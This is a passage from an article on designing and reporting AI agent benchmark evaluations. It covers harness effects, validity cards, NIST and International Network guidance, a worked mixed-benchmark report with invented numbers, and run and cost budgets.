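The card has gaps, though. An entry such as "minimal descriptions" would not show that the description of the database tool for the Danish branch item omits the unit (thousands), so evaluators should publish the tool descriptions themselves. No layer covers the grader's accuracy or the model's reasoning effort, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points in one harness.

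To measure a harness's effect rather than just disclose which one was used, Yunbei Zhang and colleagues set a minimum design of two models, each run in the same two harnesses on the same tasks. The evaluator keeps the task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules constant. The harnesses must differ in a way that could plausibly affect the results, such as a new error format or an added check. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent in the first harness and 78 in the second, while model B scores 70 in both. Switching to the second harness raises A's score by 8 percentage points but doesn't change B's, an interaction that the evaluator could not detect by testing in only one harness.

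They also propose taking three measurements from transcripts: how often an agent recovers from an error within a given number of steps, how much relevant material stays in its context, and how long a correction takes to reach the model. These measurements could show which layer to examine, but none were computed for the paper's own experiment.

### The validity card

A Harness Card describes a test without judging it. The validity card from Yonghong Zhang and colleagues uses the results of audits like those described earlier to limit what anyone may conclude from a score:

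| Audit result | What the score may describe |
|---|---|
| The grader recognises correct work, the model makes the relevant decisions, and runs can be replayed exactly | The model's capability |
| The grader recognises correct work, but the harness is uncontrolled | The model and harness together |
| The grader checks only form | How well the agent's report fits the format |
| The grader checks calls against a specification, and nobody has examined the harness | How well the calls fit the specification |

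BFCL's card lists two passes and six untested items, marked "not probed". Each card also includes an invalid interpretation of the results, which for τ-bench is treating a ranking from one harness as a ranking of models.

A card is only as reliable as the evidence for each entry. τ-bench fails the item on the model's decisions because one model's reward differed by 0.267 between harnesses. But when Yonghong Zhang and colleagues repeated one combination without changing anything, its reward rose from 0.733 to 0.867, about half that difference. The comparison also changed the whole harness, not just one part, so "not probed" might have been a fairer entry.

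### Proposals for a common framework

Pengyu Zhu and colleagues propose removing differences between harnesses rather than describing them. Benchmark authors would supply tasks with automatic checks, tools with declared side effects, and an environment that resets to a fixed version. A shared framework would handle prompts, memory and tool calls identically for every model. Evaluators would report the framework's version number with each score and compare only scores from the same version.

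They also oppose reducing the result to one number. They would have evaluators report correctness, number of steps, tokens and time, and call one model strictly better only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Many comparisons would have no winner, which is less convenient than a leaderboard but more accurate.

Even with a fixed harness, an agent may succeed because of what it can look up. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* therefore separates the model, the scaffold (the harness) and the "world" around them. Its reporting template has headings for identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applies the template to public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems, where dividing a problem into subgoals and checking steps with a proof assistant can help a great deal. The reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution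 from this support.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and covers both language models and agent systems. According to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to document test settings, consider publishing results for individual items, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

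The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement rather than an optional setting. They run each task five times, and they also ask for tests with reworded prompts, altered data formats and injected tool faults.

NIST separately advises benchmark designers to standardise which tools agents may use, partly to prevent cheating and partly to make results comparable.

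The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators identify the sub-components of whatever they are measuring and measure them separately, or at least avoid confounding them. It also recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the code version, the prompts and the scoring settings. These recommendations are close to what a report on a mixed benchmark should follow, but the document excludes agent evaluations from its scope. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other sources for guidance on designing harnesses and test environments.

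NIST's templates for public documentation leave a similar gap. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and parameters alone. It leaves whole systems to future work because practices for documenting them are less mature.

### Current practice

Some evaluators already disclose the harness prominently. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels its results as Standard or Provider Adapter and explains how each harness handles the model's earlier work.

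Company announcements are less consistent. OpenAI left the harness behind GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score out of its opening summary. Anthropic disclosed much more about Claude Mythos Preview's results on Humanity's Last Exam, including the tools and context limits, but not how many questions the model answered correctly only with tools and how many only without them.

### A report for a mixed benchmark

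A useful report for a benchmark of 50 knowledge-heavy and 50 tool-heavy items could present its main results in one table, like the one below, which uses invented numbers. Each model attempts every item three times in each harness, with and without tools. For the tool-heavy items, the question in the version without tools includes the necessary data.

| | Model A, harness 1 | Model A, harness 2 | Model B, harness 1 | Model B, harness 2 |
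|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All items, with tools** | **70%** | **78%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| Knowledge-heavy, with tools | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Knowledge-heavy, without tools | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Tool-heavy, with tools | 60% | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| Tool-heavy, data printed | 80% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Tool-heavy runs that retrieved the right data | 75% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Refusals in 300 runs with tools | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
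| Environment errors in 300 runs with tools | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The models tie in harness 1, but for different reasons. Model A does better whenever it has the data, but loses 20 points on the tool-heavy items when it must fetch the data itself. Most of that loss occurs before the data arrives, according to the stage score in the sixth row. If harness 2 differs only in retrying failed calls, retries recover 16 of the 20 points. This doesn't prove that orchestration caused the loss, since better tools might have made the retries unnecessary.

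Refusals and environment errors are too rare here to explain the gaps, but readers can only know this if the evaluator counts them separately. For instance, when a model can't produce a full set of outputs, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect. The rule is clear, but readers can't tell from the total alone how many points a model lost because of it.

The report should also give an interval for each score. For 70 per cent on 100 items with three repeats, a 95 per cent interval extends about 5 points either way if the repeats are as informative as new items, and about 9 points if all three always agree. The true figure usually lies between these. For the 60 per cent on only 50 tool-heavy items, the range is 8 to 14 points. A 3-point lead would therefore mean little. The 16-point gain would probably stand out from chance, unless harness 2 also lost many items that harness 1 got right,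 which is why the report should list gains and losses by item. (NIST has also published statistical methods that often estimate such uncertainty more precisely.)

Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings before the test begins, using items that are not in the test. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final score. For a 100-item benchmark, that could leave only 25 items for the final score, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way if each item is attempted once. A small benchmark therefore needs a separate set of practice items.

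Alongside the table, the evaluator should publish both Harness Cards, the exact tool descriptions, the model versions and reasoning efforts, and the transcripts. A sample of grading decisions checked by people would show whether the grader can be trusted.

### What it costs and what to cut

This design takes 2,400 runs (100 items × 2 models × 2 harnesses × 2 tool conditions × 3 repeats). With the five repeats that the Princeton researchers use, it would take 4,000.

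Yunbei Zhang and colleagues report a cost of $215.79 for nine combinations of model and harness on 100 coding tasks. That is 24 cents per attempt if the figure covers one run per combination, or 12 cents if it covers both of their runs. At those rates, 2,400 attempts would cost roughly $580 or $290. At the average price of a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, about $1.84, they would cost about $4,400. Runs without tools should be cheaper, while long tasks with a leading model could cost far more.

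People's time may be the larger burden. Experts took 27 minutes per failure to label the Who&When dataset. At that rate, reading all 336 failed runs with tools in the invented results would take about 150 hours, and reading a random sample of 50 would take about 23.

Few evaluators need the whole design, and the purpose determines what to drop:

| Purpose | Keep | Drop first | Runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
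| Choose between two complete systems | Each system as sold, with repeats | Versions without tools and the harness swap | 600 |
| Decide what to repair in one agent | Both tool conditions, both harnesses, stage scores | The second model | 1,200 |
| Decide which model is the stronger agent | Both models in both harnesses | Versions without tools | 1,200 |
| Decide which model knows more | Versions without tools, in one harness | Runs with tools | 600 |

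For the third purpose, an evaluator who needs further savings should reduce the number of repeated runs before the number of harnesses, because more repeated runs can't correct for a harness that happens to suit one of the models.

An evaluator who wants the full comparison can still skip 600 runs by using only one harness for the versions without tools. The risk is small if that harness passes the question straight to the model, unlike Gringras's map-reduce harness.

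### When the total is enough

A company buying a finished agent gets the model and the harness together, so it could object that it doesn't need most of these disclosures. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues accept that agents are deployed this way, and the objection is right when the company is choosing between two finished systems by comparing them on representative tasks.

Even this buyer needs results from repeated runs, however. One agent with a score of 70 per cent may fail the same 30 per cent of tasks every time, while another fails different tasks on each run. The buyer could assign the tasks the first agent fails to people, but would have to check all of the second agent's work. The Princeton researchers add that 90 per cent accuracy may be adequate when a person reviews the output but not when nobody does.

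The overall accuracy score is not enough to decide what to repair or which model is stronger. The buyer also cannot use it to predict how a newly released model would work in the same harness.

### Why one common harness is not enough

Another objection is that evaluators wouldn't need a second harness if they all agreed on the first. A common harness makes comparisons fairer because no model gets better retries or a larger memory than the others. It also avoids a problem with commercial harnesses. Pengyu Zhu and colleagues point out that companies tune these for their own models, so testing a competitor's model in one partly measures how well that model works with a harness designed for another.

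But a harness with a neutral owner can still favor some models. BFCL's prompt has about 200 words and mainly specifies the output format. The prompt in smolagents, the open-source harness that Pengyu Zhu and colleagues recommend as a reference, has about 2,000 words, including worked examples and instructions for planning and replanning. A model that plans poorly without help may gain more from the longer prompt than one that plans well.

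In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's generalist harness, which is based on smolagents, o3 fixed no software bugs. If everyone had adopted this harness, the comparison would have been fair in that all models faced the same conditions, but it would not have shown what o3 could do in SWE-Agent.

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a search assistant reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. This is weaker evidence because the reported gains across models were all between 2.1 and 2.2 points. If these two models gained that much, they must have been almost tied without the assistant.

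A ranking needs fixed conditions, as Pengyu Zhu and colleagues argue, but the report should name the harness that produced it. The claim that one model is stronger becomes more credible if two quite different harnesses rank the models in the same order. If the orders differ, the evaluator should publish both.

Evaluators have to choose the harnesses before they see the results. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues warn that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from trying several harnesses and publishing the one that makes its model look best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. For a mixed benchmark, that plan should state the harnesses, the number of repeats, how each item is classified, and how refusals and crashes will be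 handled.
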